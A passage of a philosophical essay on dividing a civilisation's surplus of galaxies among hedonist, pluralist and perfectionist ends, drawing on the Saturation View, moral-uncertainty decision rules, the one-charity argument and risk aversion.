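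She could avoid this by subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. But a million galaxies of suffering and a million galaxies of equal happiness would then cancel out, and adding one utopian solar system would make the whole nearly as good as possible. Either way, her view is satiable only in a strange sense. The first way of counting gives her a reason to use less of the surplus, and the second allows a little extra good to make up for suffering on any scale.

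### Several goods at once

It is tempting to think that a pluralist is easier to satisfy than a hedonist, because she wants a balance of things and would soon have plenty of each. Suppose the value of her civilisation is

v = (happiness × knowledge × freedom)^(1/3).

Suppose a pluralist values a civilisation at v, the cube root of the product of its happiness, wisdom and freedom. If happiness doubles while the other two stay the same, v rises by only 26%, and if happiness alone grows a thousandfold, v grows tenfold. Increasing one good alone therefore adds less and less value. But if all three double, v doubles too. A second galaxy as happy, wise and free as the first is worth as much to her as the first, and a third of the surplus is worth a third of the whole. The same is true for a pluralist who values a civilisation by its scarcest good, since doubling every good also doubles the smallest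 amount.

The exponent determines how many galaxies the pluralist wants, while her need for several goods affects only how she uses each one. With an exponent of 1/6 instead of 1/3, doubling everything would multiply v by only 1.41. With no root, it would multiply v by eight, and the pluralist would be more reluctant to share than a linear hedonist, because a third of the surplus would be worth only 1/27 as much to her as the whole.

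Some goods may not double when resources do. Perhaps knowledge matters as a stock of important truths that someone has discovered, and a civilisation that owns a few galaxies will have found nearly all of them. If knowledge stops growing while happiness and freedom keep growing, a third of the surplus is worth about 48% as much to the pluralist as the whole. If freedom also stops growing, the figure is 69%. The pluralist becomes fully satiable only when none of her goods can grow any further. A pluralist who instead values the knowledge and freedom each person has, multiplied by the number of people, has no such stopping point, because new people can learn truths that others have already discovered.

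Pluralism is also demanding if the value of the future is the product of several factors, as in a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They might include how well a civilisation treats digital minds, how much diversity it has, and how it trades happiness against suffering. With five factors, the average factor scores 0.5 but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score even half that.

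The five scores measure how well people use resources, so the model doesn't show how value changes as resources grow from one galaxy to twenty billion. But it suggests that a pluralist should care a lot about who runs her share. If value is linear in scale, a third of the surplus at a quality of 0.48 is worth 0.16, almost five times as much as the whole surplus at a quality of 0.034. She would then do better with a third run by careful pluralists than with all of it under a government that is merely better than most.

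The exact numbers depend on the factors being independent. If a single decision process set all five scores, so that they were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times higher. A civilisation that got one thing right would then probably get the others right too, and the pluralist could worry less about her favourite end being handled badly.

### Achievements

A perfectionist who adds up achievements is as insatiable as a hedonist who adds up pleasures. To her, two galaxies that each produce a great body of mathematics are twice as good as one, at least if the mathematics differs. A perfectionist who averages over minds wants each mind to develop as far as it can, and beyond some number of minds she has no reason to create more. A third option, less natural for a hedonist, is to judge a world only by its highest achievement, such as its greatest mind, proof or symphony.

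Sider's formula can express this whole range of perfectionist views. It would rank achievements instead of people, from greatest to least, and divide the value of each by the next power of r. If r is 1, the perfectionist adds up the values. If r is 2, infinitely many equally great achievements are worth only twice as much as one. If r is extremely large, effectively only the greatest achievement counts. The formula favors the top of the list, which looks unfair when the list contains people's well-being, but many perfectionists would want this for achievements.

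Whether a perfectionist who cares about the greatest achievements can be satiated depends on how many resources those achievements require. If the greatest possible symphony needs a mind no larger than a planet, she can have it with a tiny share of the resources and give away the other galaxies almost without loss. But the best achievements might need minds that keep growing, since a larger mind could probably hold a plan with more layers of sub-plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the ceilings on friendship, love and art might be as high as the ceiling on experience.

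Physics limits how much of the surplus one mind could use. A signal takes about 2.5 million years to travel from the Milky Way to Andromeda, and the expansion of space will eventually carry separate clusters of galaxies out of contact. A large cluster has about a thousand galaxies, while the affectable universe has about twenty billion. Unless a civilisation could gather matter from far away before contact ended, the largest joint project would therefore use about one part in twenty million of the affectable universe. Even a desire for giant minds seems satiable with far less than the whole.

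More galaxies would still give the perfectionist more attempts at the peak. Suppose each galaxy makes one attempt, and the heights of the results follow a bell curve. Cutting the number of attempts from twenty billion to a third of that lowers the expected best result by less than 0.2 standard deviations, so she is almost fully satisfied with her third. But if the distribution is fat-tailed, with the chance of exceeding a given height inversely proportional to the square of that height, a third of the attempts gives a best result only about 58% as high. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the popularity of creative works and the citations of scientific papers follow fat-tailed distributions. Popularity is a poor measure of greatness, but this pattern is some reason to doubt that a peak perfectionist would give up most of the surplus for little in return.

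Many perfectionists would also say that achieving something new is better than repeating it, so the first person to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth. William MacAskill uses this example, along with the replicas of Michelangelo's *David*, to introduce a theory in which a new experience is likewise better than a repeated one.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill developed the theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and describes it in Forethought's draft essay *The Saturation View* (2026). He compares Variety, a world of extremely varied people who all have excellent lives, with Homogeneity, a world of the same size in which everyone is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better.

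Nearly all theories of population ethics imply the opposite because they include two principles. Pareto holds that if two worlds contain the same people, one is better if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Anonymity holds that two worlds with the same number of people at each level of well-being are equally good. By Pareto, raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement. The resulting world would have the same levels of well-being as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two would be equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. With digital minds, people could build Homogeneity, and anyone who accepts both principles and has a fixed stock of resources should copy the most efficient life as often as possible.

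The Saturation View replaces the two principles with versions that hold variety fixed. It arranges every possible kind of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. An experience adds its well-being to its own place in the landscape and to the places nearby. The value of each place is a concave function of the well-being there, with a ceiling. The value of the world is the sum of these values, minus a similar sum for bad experiences. Near-duplicates add less and less value because they contribute to the same region, while a new kind of joy contributes to a different region, where returns have not yet diminished.

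The draft illustrates this with nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. The central kind has only very weak experiences, and the other eight have stronger ones. A strong experience spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A cell that receives x units of well-being contributes x/(x + 1) to the world's value. An experience from the middle of one side reaches six cells, so its copies can never be worth more than 6 in total. A world that uses all the kinds can approach 9.

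Sixty units of well-being in copies of one such kind give a value of about 5.5. Divided equally among the eight strong kinds, the same sixty units give 7.7. Even 600 units in copies of one kind give only 5.9, less than sixty units divided among eight. With just 0.6 units, the values are about 0.55 for one kind and 0.56 for eight, so for small populations the view is close to simple addition.

This gives even someone certain of the Saturation View a reason to divide resources among many uses, but it doesn't make that person satiable. MacAskill supposes that the real landscape has at least trillions of trillions of regions and suggests, as an example, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling in one of them. On these figures, getting halfway everywhere takes 10⁶⁰ experiences. With 10⁴⁵ blissful beings per galaxy, the number Häggström used,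 the surplus could support about 2 × 10⁵⁵ beings. If each had one experience, they would fall short of halfway by a factor of 50,000, and value would rise almost in proportion to resources as long as people kept moving on to new kinds of experience. If each had a million different experiences, they would be well past halfway. Nobody knows the right figures, but on many of them a believer in the Saturation View would want the whole surplus, to create as many different joys as possible.

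Her varied galaxies would not hedge between theories as a division among hedonists, pluralists and perfectionists would. MacAskill favours experiences as the basic units of value, so if well-being is just pleasure, the galaxies might contain countless forms of bliss but no free or lasting persons. A pluralist could find this as empty as hedonium. The theory can also count achievements or pieces of knowledge as units, and the variety would then include them, but someone has to choose the units first.

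### What critics say about variety

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and no one better off. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replies that the preference for Variety concerns the pattern of value in the world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. This is a fair reply for a pluralist, who already believes that these things have value of their own, but a hedonist who accepts it has given up the view that value lies only in how lives feel.

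He also argues from choices within a life. Most people offered an extremely long life would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if the repetition never bored them. If the boundaries between persons don't matter morally, we should make the same choice across lives. But no single being would experience all the joys of a varied universe, as a person does in a varied life. The analogy works best for someone who believes, as MacAskill puts it, that "we are all living one life", which is much more controversial than preferring a varied life.

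A reader of the same post suggests that much of the problem lies in the theory of well-being. If relationships are good in themselves, and people need to differ from one another to have good ones, then copies of a single person would not be well off, and the smallest unit worth copying would be a whole community. The reader sees nothing obviously wrong with copying an improved Earth repeatedly. A pluralist who agrees could use the surplus to create identical civilisations, and would value resources linearly at the scale of galaxies without any special rule about variety.

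On the Saturation View, a second copy of an experience is worth nearly as much as the first, and further copies lose much of their value only when there are already many similar experiences. Another view counts perfect copies as a single experience. A hedonist who held that view could get around it by changing the shade of a background object in each copy, and would end up with a universe of almost identical minds. On the Saturation View, such a small change would make almost no difference.

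Other objections concern the ceiling. One reader of Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* points out that if some kind of perfect bliss is already abundant enough, giving one person a sweet with a completely new taste could be better than giving that bliss to any number of people who now have bad lives. MacAskill can reply that this happens only after astronomical numbers of similar experiences, and that a faint pleasure adds very little value. But those numbers could be reached when surplus resources are being spent, so a planner who followed the view might someday have to choose a trivial novelty over another galaxy of people with wonderful but familiar lives.

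Another reader asks why there should be a ceiling at all, since a logarithm would also give diminishing returns. MacAskill's reason is that there is only so much landscape to fill. A finite landscape limits the number of regions, but each region could still contribute an unlimited amount of value. With a logarithm in every region, the view would still favour variety, but it would no longer protect against gambles on tiny chances of vast populations. So someone who divides the surplus for the sake of variety need not accept that value has a limit.

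If the universe beyond our reach is infinite and varied enough, every region of the landscape may already be full, and nothing we do with the surplus would add more than an infinitely small amount of value. Forethought acknowledges in its draft that this may be our situation. MacAskill leans towards a version in which an extra experience in a full region still adds an infinitely small amount rather than nothing, which would at least let us rank our options. In a finite universe, the value of what we do depends less on distant populations under his view than under most variable-value views. The values of two populations that occupy different parts of the landscape add together, so distant aliens reduce the value of our galaxies only if their experiences resemble ours.

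MacAskill regards suffering as the hardest problem for the view. If bad experiences also saturate, then in a world that already contains enough of some kind of torment, adding any amount of the same torment along with one barely good life can be better than adding nothing. If suffering instead adds up without limit, the worst outcomes dominate every decision that involves a chance of them. He says varied tortures needn't be worse than uniform ones, since the theory could treat all suffering as one kind. But if suffering saturates, nobody would have a reason to prevent more torment once there is enough of it.

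Variety also creates a coordination problem. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives would achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if all of them were recognisably human, since most of the landscape may belong to very different minds. MacAskill points out that people who each choose the best life for themselves might all choose the same one, creating a monoculture. People who value variety would then have a reason to agree that different groups should settle different parts of the landscape, even if they all share one moral theory.

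### How each rule treats each end

The table shows whether each end can be satiated under each rule, assuming that only our own civilisation counts, that minds stop improving at a size one galaxy can support, and that suffering is negligible.

| Rule for combining value | Hedonistic end | Pluralist end | Perfectionist end | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add across lives or achievements | Insatiable | Insatiable | Insatiable | Every good ceasing to grow with resources |
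| Average across minds | Satiable | Satiable | Satiable | Minds that keep improving with size, or a vast population elsewhere in the average |
| Variable value with a low ceiling | Satiable | Satiable | Satiable | A ceiling far above what the surplus could provide |
| Count only the best instance | Satiable | Satiable | Satiable | Peaks that keep rising steeply with more resources or more attempts |
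| Saturation View with a vast landscape | Insatiable | Insatiable | Insatiable | A landscape small enough for the surplus to fill |

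## When maximising expected value favours a split

People unsure whether hedonism, pluralism or perfectionism is right need a way to combine the three verdicts before they can divide the surplus. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as the most popular method. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of how good it is according to each moral theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory. MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* restricts the method to theories that specify how much better one option is than another, in amounts we can compare across theories.

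Philosophers often call this moral hedging. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that rationality sometimes requires people to hedge, by which he means weighing each theory's reasons by their strength and by how likely the theory is to be true. The name is slightly misleading, because a moral hedger may end up giving every galaxy to one end instead of spreading resources around as an investor who hedges would.

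Suppose a planner gives hedonism a credence of 0.5, pluralism 0.3 and perfectionism 0.2. She divides the surplus into shares x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to 1, and tries to make this score as high as possible:

0.5 × v₁(x₁) + 0.3 × v₂(x₂) + 0.2 × v₃(x₃)

Here v₁(x₁) is the value, according to hedonism, of the hedonistic end getting x₁, and likewise for the others. According to each theory, only its own end's share matters, and that end getting the whole surplus has a value of 1. Setting all three values to 1 assumes that equally much is at stake under each theory, which may well be false.

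### Where the next galaxy does the most good

Imagine that the planner moves a sliver of the surplus from the perfectionist end to the pluralist end. Her score rises by 0.3 times the value that pluralism sees in the sliver and falls by 0.2 times the value that perfectionism saw in it. If the gain is larger than the loss, she should keep going. With concave value functions, each sliver she moves gains a bit less and costs a bit more, and she should stop when

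p₁v₁′(x₁) = p₂v₂′(x₂) = p₃v₃′(x₃).

Each p is a credence, and v′ is marginal value, the rate at which value rises as an end gets more of the surplus. The best split therefore equalises credence-weighted marginal value across the ends that get a share. An end gets nothing if even its first galaxy would add less expected value than it would elsewhere.

If value is logarithmic, marginal value is proportional to 1/x, so p/x must be the same for every end and the shares equal the credences. If value is the square root of x, marginal value is proportional to 1/√x and the shares are proportional to the squares of the credences, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. If value is xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the shares are proportional to p raised to the power 1/(1 − a).

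The table assumes that all three theories have the same value function. The logarithmic row uses 1 + (log x)/23.7, which gives zero value to one galaxy out of 20 billion.

| Value of a share x | Best shares (hedonistic / pluralist / perfectionist) | Best score | Score of a 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| x^0.9 | 99.4% / 0.6% / 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
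| √x | 66% / 24% / 11% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 + (log x)/23.7 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the linear case, each unit of the surplus that the planner moves from hedonism to pluralism loses 0.5 in expected value and gains 0.3, so any move lowers the total. The 50/30/20 split has an expected value of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, about a quarter less than the 0.5 she would get by giving everything to hedonism. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the proportional split is very nearly as good as the best one.

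Slightly diminishing returns hardly change the answer that linear value functions give. Under x^0.9, a third of the surplus is worth 37% as much as the whole instead of 33%, and the best division still gives hedonism more than 99%. An argument for sharing the surplus widely therefore has to show that returns diminish sharply, not just slightly, between a few billion galaxies and 20 billion.

The linear answer is also very unstable. If the planner's credences shifted to 0.39 for hedonism and 0.41 for pluralism, all 20 billion galaxies would move from hedonism to pluralism. A planner with square-root values would move only about a quarter of the surplus after the same shift. With linear values and exactly tied credences, every division between the two would have the same expected value.

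In the linear case with equal stakes, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same recommendation as best-guess allocation. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that acting on one's favourite theory makes the answer depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the planner notices that her hedonism is two theories, each with credence 0.25, that disagree about some obscure question but both recommend hedonium. Pluralism, at 0.3, is now her favourite, so best-guess allocation would give it the whole surplus. Maximising expected choiceworthiness adds the two hedonist credences together, so its recommendation stays the same.

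The rule of equalising credence-weighted marginal value fails if value is superlinear. With v = x², it gives shares of about 19%, 32% and 48%, with the largest going to the least likely theory. This division has the lowest possible expected value, 0.097. The best division again gives everything to hedonism.

### A reserve for satiable ends

The theories' value functions can differ in shape. Suppose the hedonist adds up pleasure, so her value is linear, while the pluralist and perfectionist hold satiable views with value 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is one millionth of the surplus, or 20,000 galaxies.

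The first galaxy that the planner assigns should go to the pluralist end, where it raises the score about 600,000 times as much as it would at the hedonistic end. The pluralist gets the first 8,000 or so. By then the pluralist's marginal value has fallen far enough for the perfectionist's first galaxy to match it, and after that both ends grow together. The planner should stop feeding them when their credence-weighted marginal value falls to the hedonist's constant 0.5. For an end with credence p, this happens at

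x = k × log(p/(0.5k)).

The pluralist's share is 13.3k and the perfectionist's is 12.9k, or about 0.0013% of the surplus each. In galaxies, they get roughly 266,000 and 258,000, and the hedonist gets the other 19,999,476,000 or so. The satiable ends fall short of complete fulfilment by two or three parts in a million. The score is 0.99999, compared with 0.75 for a 50/30/20 split and 0.5 for giving everything to the hedonist. A planner who gives everything to the hedonist because hedonism is her best guess therefore loses half of the achievable score, and adds only about 524,000 galaxies, or 0.0026%, to the hedonist's share.

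This is Shulman and Bostrom's lopsided division again, with moral theories in place of humans and super-beneficiaries. The pluralist and the perfectionist get far less than a proportional share, but it would be odd for them to complain, since by their own standards they already have nearly everything.

The size of the reserve depends on k in a way that isn't obvious. The table uses the same credences, with each bounded function rescaled so that the whole surplus is still worth 1.

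| k, as a share of the surplus | Hedonistic | Pluralist | Perfectionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 99.997% | 0.0013% | 0.0013% |
| 1% | 92% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When k is as large as the surplus, the surplus can't come close to satisfying the satiable ends, and the hedonist view prevails because of its higher credence. The reserve is large only at intermediate values of k, where the satiable ends need a substantial part of the surplus but can still be nearly satisfied.

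Nobody knows k, but reserving more than necessary loses little. If k were 0.1% of the surplus, the reserve of 0.0013% would give the pluralist only about 1.3% of the possible value. A reserve of 1% for each satiable end would secure 99.995%, and would lower the planner's score by only 0.01 if it proved unnecessary. She should accept this loss if she thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that k is that large.

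### When the linear theory is unlikely

If the linear theory has a credence of only 0.1 and two satiable theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.3, the satiable ends get 15.6k and 14.9k, and the linear end still gets 99.997% of the surplus. If the linear theory's credence were one in a million, its end would get 99.995%. Credence enters the formula only through a logarithm, so even very large changes in it barely alter the shares.

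This looks like fanaticism, where a theory the planner thinks is almost certainly wrong determines what she does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but spends nearly all her time and money on them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, giving up nearly everything she thinks is probably worth doing. In the reserve case, the split loses less than one part in a million of the possible value according to the theories that have 90% of the planner's credence. The galaxies go to the end favoured by the unlikely theory because they would add little value according to the others, which seems a much less troubling reason.

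The theory the planner thinks likeliest may well be satiable. Suppose she gives 0.5 to a hedonism that averages over minds, 0.3 to a pluralism that adds up good lives, and 0.2 to a perfectionism that counts only the greatest achievements. Nearly all of the surplus goes to the pluralism, even though she has more credence in hedonism. In general, the satiable theories get their small reserves, and the linear theory with the most credence gets everything else. If two theories are linear, with credences of 0.1 and 0.09, the first gets everything beyond the reserves. The calculation therefore does not divide the bulk of the surplus between rival linear ends, however many reserves she sets aside.

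### The argument for giving to one charity

In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) similarly argues that ordinary donors who want to help should give to one charity. Someone who has decided on CARE wouldn't change her mind on hearing that a stranger had just given it the same amount, so her own first gift is no reason to send the next one to the American Cancer Society. Landsburg suspects that donors who spread their gifts want to feel good about giving.

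*The one charity theorem*, an informal mathematical note, gives the reason. It treats the total good done as a smooth function of the amounts that each charity receives. If the gift is small, the total rises at a roughly fixed rate with the amount given to each charity, so the donor maximises it by giving all her money to the charity with the highest rate. Uncertainty, even about her own values, doesn't change this, because the function already includes her credences. So a small donor who is unsure whether human or animal suffering matters more should still choose one charity.

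The note requires the function to be smooth, which rules out cases where a charity needs an exact sum to reach some threshold. It also requires the gift to be small, because a large donor can use up the best opportunities. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* points out that the charity with the best use for a donor's first dollar may not have the best use for the next one after receiving $100,000. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to big grant-making institutions and not to typical individuals.

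A planner who decides for the whole surplus can't assume that her gift is small. But the proof needs that assumption only to approximate a curve with a straight line. If the value functions are already straight lines from the first galaxy to the twenty-billionth, the planner should still choose one end. Dropping the assumption helps the case for a split only if the value functions curve at the scale of the whole surplus.

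The small donor's argument would still apply if no single planner were in charge and 20 billion settlers each controlled one galaxy. Each should give her whole galaxy to a single end, but which end depends on what the others are doing. In the reserve example, if the settlers all thought nobody had yet provided for pluralism, they would all choose it, and pluralism would get 20 billion galaxies when it needed 266,000. They would have to watch one another, or agree in advance, to reach the division a single planner would choose.

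Real donors mostly don't act on the argument. In an experiment by Clair Null, 200 donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities with similar missions. Most gave to more than one of the development charities, even when the experimenters matched gifts to some at higher rates, and so gave up matching funds worth 25% of the value of their gifts. Null attributes two-thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the personal satisfaction of giving, which gives people a taste for variety. That is a poor reason to split a surplus that belongs to everyone. She thinks the remaining donors were averse to risk in the good they did, which might be a better reason.

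### Aversion to moral risk

A planner might accept that value is linear under every theory and still dislike a 50% chance of having spent everything on the wrong end. She can build this attitude into the calculation by applying a concave function φ to each theory's value before averaging:

0.5 × φ(x₁) + 0.3 × φ(x₂) + 0.2 × φ(x₃)

The arithmetic is the same as before, so the best split is 50/30/20 if φ is a logarithm and 66/24/11 if φ is a square root. The reason for splitting is different, but only in who discounts the later galaxies. With concave value functions, the hedonist herself thinks the ten-billionth galaxy adds less than the first. Here the hedonist thinks they are equally good, and the planner discounts the later one because she doesn't want hedonism to get so far ahead of other theories that might be true.

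Lara Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* argues that risk-avoidance can be a good reason to divide money between charities. In her theory, a person starts with the value she is sure of getting and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probabilities. Applied to the surplus with linear theories, giving everything to hedonism has an even chance of a value of 1, which is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Equal thirds guarantee 0.333 whichever theory is true, and the 50/30/20 split comes to 0.314. Equal thirds are the best division, so at this level of caution the credences don't affect the shares. Someone who raises probabilities to the power 1.2 is still risk-averse, but she should give everything to hedonism.

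Buchak makes a similar case for people who dislike ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities. Suppose a planner considers only hedonism and pluralism, both linear in resources, and can say only that her credence in hedonism is between 0.35 and 0.65. Giving everything to either end might have an expected value as low as 0.35. An even split has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the right credence is, so a planner who judges each option by its lowest possible expected value will split.

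The intuitive support for such attitudes comes mostly from cases about lives. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines a thousand people with a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody, while another will certainly save 400. Many people prefer to save the 400, and Zhao accepts that this doesn't seem obviously wrong. His cases concern uncertainty about consequences, but he quotes the philosopher Rosenthal, who makes the same point about moral uncertainty. She thinks it can be reckless to do something that might be wonderful or horrific, even if a harmless alternative is no better on average.

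Zhao also argues against risk aversion. Over 100 independent decisions like the disease case, the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of doing no better than the safe one. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the higher expected value throughout a long series of decisions, and that this should guide each choice. I see no way to extend this argument to the surplus, because there is only one surplus and every galaxy in it depends on the same moral question, so if hedonism is false, it is false for all 20 billion of them. A planner who also considers other moral decisions would have a series of sorts, but this decision would be so much larger than the rest that they could hardly make up for a bad outcome.

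Snowden rejects risk aversion for a different reason. He thinks people may be cautious with their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when choosing between gambles that affect others. This is plausible when the uncertainty is about how many people a charity will help, but less clearly relevant when the planner is unsure what welfare is, or whether anything besides welfare matters.

### Splitting the galaxies or spinning a wheel

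A more damaging objection comes from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of James, who has a fixed budget for charity and doesn't know how to weigh poverty against animal welfare. Many people in his position want to fund both. If each theory's value is linear in money, maximising expected choiceworthiness can't explain this preference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it can be explained by a rule from bargaining theory that amounts to averaging the logarithms of each theory's expected value.

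But the logarithmic rule ranks a lottery equal to a split if each theory's expected share is the same. Suppose the planner spins a wheel that gives the whole surplus to hedonism with probability 0.5, to pluralism with probability 0.3 and to perfectionism with probability 0.2. Each theory's expected share is then what it would get from a 50/30/20 split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be equally content to toss a weighted coin for all of it. They conclude that either value isn't linear in such cases or splitting isn't better.

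The planner could avoid this by applying φ to the amount each theory ends up with instead of its expected amount. If φ is the square root, the wheel scores 0.38 and the 50/30/20 split scores 0.61, so she prefers to split. But this rule can make her overrule every moral theory she believes might be true, on the grounds that she isn't sure which one is. Suppose she can keep half of the surplus for certain or take a 60% chance of the whole and otherwise get nothing, and she has to divide whatever she gets between the ends in fixed proportions. All three theories are linear, so they all favour the gamble. Her rule favours the certain half, because 0.6 is less than √0.5, or about 0.71.

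She must also decide what to be cautious about. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that ordinary donors' splitting can be explained by their aversion to risk in the difference they make themselves, but not by aversion to risk in the total amount of good in the world. The first kind of aversion is the one that violates stochastic dominance in the example of the steady and risky projects.

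If a planner controls the whole surplus, being cautious about the difference she makes is closer to being cautious about how good the universe is, since her difference is everything our civilisation can still add. The two attitudes can still recommend different splits if there is value elsewhere. Suppose the whole surplus is worth 1, each theory finds T units of value in the rest of the universe, and the planner applies a logarithm to the total, T + x, where x is the share that theory receives. With T at zero, the best split is 50/30/20. At 0.5, perfectionism gets nothing and the other two theories split the surplus 75/25. At 1.5 and above, hedonism gets everything. A few distant civilisations doing moderately well by the standards of all three theories would therefore be enough for this cautious planner to give everything to the theory she thinks most likely. She can keep the split by ignoring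 those civilisations, but then she is being cautious about the difference she makes and not about how good the universe is.

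## Comparing what is at stake between moral theories

The planner with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in hedonism, pluralism and perfectionism assumed that the whole surplus was worth 1 under each theory. Her answer depends on that assumption as much as on her credences. Suppose value is linear in resources under all three theories, but the surplus matters twice as much if pluralism is true as if hedonism is true. Giving everything to the pluralist end then has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the hedonistic end, so all 20 billion galaxies go to the pluralist end instead. To maximise expected value, she needs a common scale for comparing what is at stake under every theory she takes seriously.

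### Why nothing in the theories fixes a scale

Choices between gambles determine a value function except for its zero and its unit. A hedonist can therefore multiply her value function by a million without changing any of her choices, but her hedonism would then count a million times as much in an average with other theories.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give an example with two worlds. World A has four people with an average well-being of 50, a total of 200. World B has sixteen people with an average of 25, a total of 400. Someone with credence 0.5 in each of the total and average views might calculate that B is better by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But she could equally well multiply the average view's values by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, and then A is better by about 12.5 million.

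A decision-maker could compare two theories by giving something they agree on the same value under both, but the result depends on what she picks. Suppose a hedonist and a pluralist both value the pleasure in a good human life at 1. The pluralist values the friendships and knowledge in that life at another 1, and thinks pleasure without them is worth nothing. Suppose also that a galaxy of hedonium holds as much pleasure as a trillion good lives, that the pluralist values a pluralist galaxy at a trillion good lives, and that the decision-maker has a credence of 0.3 in pluralism and 0.5 in hedonism. It seems reasonable to equate either a unit of pleasure or a good life across the two theories. If she equates a unit of pleasure, the pluralist's galaxy is worth twice the hedonist's, and the pluralist end has the higher expected value. If she equates a good life, the galaxies are worth the same,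 and the hedonistic end has the higher expected value.

Tarsney thinks comparisons should rest on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that explain why they assign the values they do. This might favour giving pleasure the same value in hedonism and pluralism, if the pluralist accepts the hedonist's reasons for valuing it and just adds other goods. The approach helps less in comparing the hedonist with a perfectionist who thinks pleasure has no value.

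Several philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that no such comparisons exist. Greaves and Ord describe three ways to resist that conclusion. One is to match theories on their content, as above. Another is to use only the structure of each theory's value function, for instance by giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. The third is to suppose that every complete moral theory already has a place on a universal scale. Ordinary hedonism and a hedonism on which everything matters twice as much would then be different theories, and a planner would divide her credence between them. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist position, on which each person must adopt some scale but may rationally choose from a wide range. If that is right, two planners with the same credences and value functions could give the surplus to different ends without either making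 a mistake.

### Acting on the favourite theory

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord define the choiceworthiness of an option as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. They argue that when theories are comparable, people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat any other kind. We use the same rules for uncertainty about biology as for uncertainty about mathematics, so a special rule for uncertainty about morality would be arbitrary.

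Best-guess allocation rests on such a special rule, My Favourite Theory, under which a person should do what is permitted by the theory she considers most likely to be true. Its great advantage is that it needs no common scale, so even someone who agrees with Broome can follow it.

The simple version of the rule has odd results when two theories are tied for highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. He could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, which the pro-life view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, which the pro-choice view permits. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, therefore add that a person with tied favourites may follow only a theory that she hasn't violated more recently than the others. If her favourite theory permits several options, she chooses among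 them using the next theory in order of credence.

They also answer the complaint that splitting one theory into two can change which theory is the favourite. They count two theories as one if the person is certain that she will never face a choice in which they require different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost any two theories will then count as separate, so nobody will have much credence in any of them. A planner might have a credence of 0.98 in pluralism, spread evenly over 98 versions that weigh friendship against knowledge slightly differently, and 0.02 in one exact form of hedonism. The versions of pluralism require slightly different uses of the galaxies, so they count as separate theories with 0.01 each. Hedonism is then her favourite theory, so she turns everything into hedonium.

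Gustafsson has since suggested grouping theories whose values a person can compare, finding the group with the highest total credence and maximising expected choiceworthiness within it. This would solve the planner's problem if her 98 versions of pluralism are comparable with one another. But it gives up much of the rule's advantage, because she now needs a common scale within each group. If her theories aren't comparable, she still ends up with hedonium.

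A person could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right, which makes the number of theories irrelevant. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. In their example, Susan must choose between three treatments and thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. The first treatment is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. Susan should surely choose the third, although she is certain that it is wrong.

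Any division of the surplus between linear ends is like the third treatment in that it is wrong under every theory the planner thinks might be true. Susan's case shows that this objection isn't decisive. But her compromise is only slightly worse than the best option under either view, while an even split between two linear ends loses half the surplus's possible value under both. Her case therefore supports a small reserve much more strongly than an even split.

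My Favourite Theory rules out even the reserve. Suppose the favourite is a satiable hedonism with k set at 20,000 galaxies in its value function. A million galaxies would give it all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of its maximum value. A linear pluralism with only slightly lower credence would still get none of the other 19,999 million galaxies, because hedonium there would add a little more value under the favourite theory.

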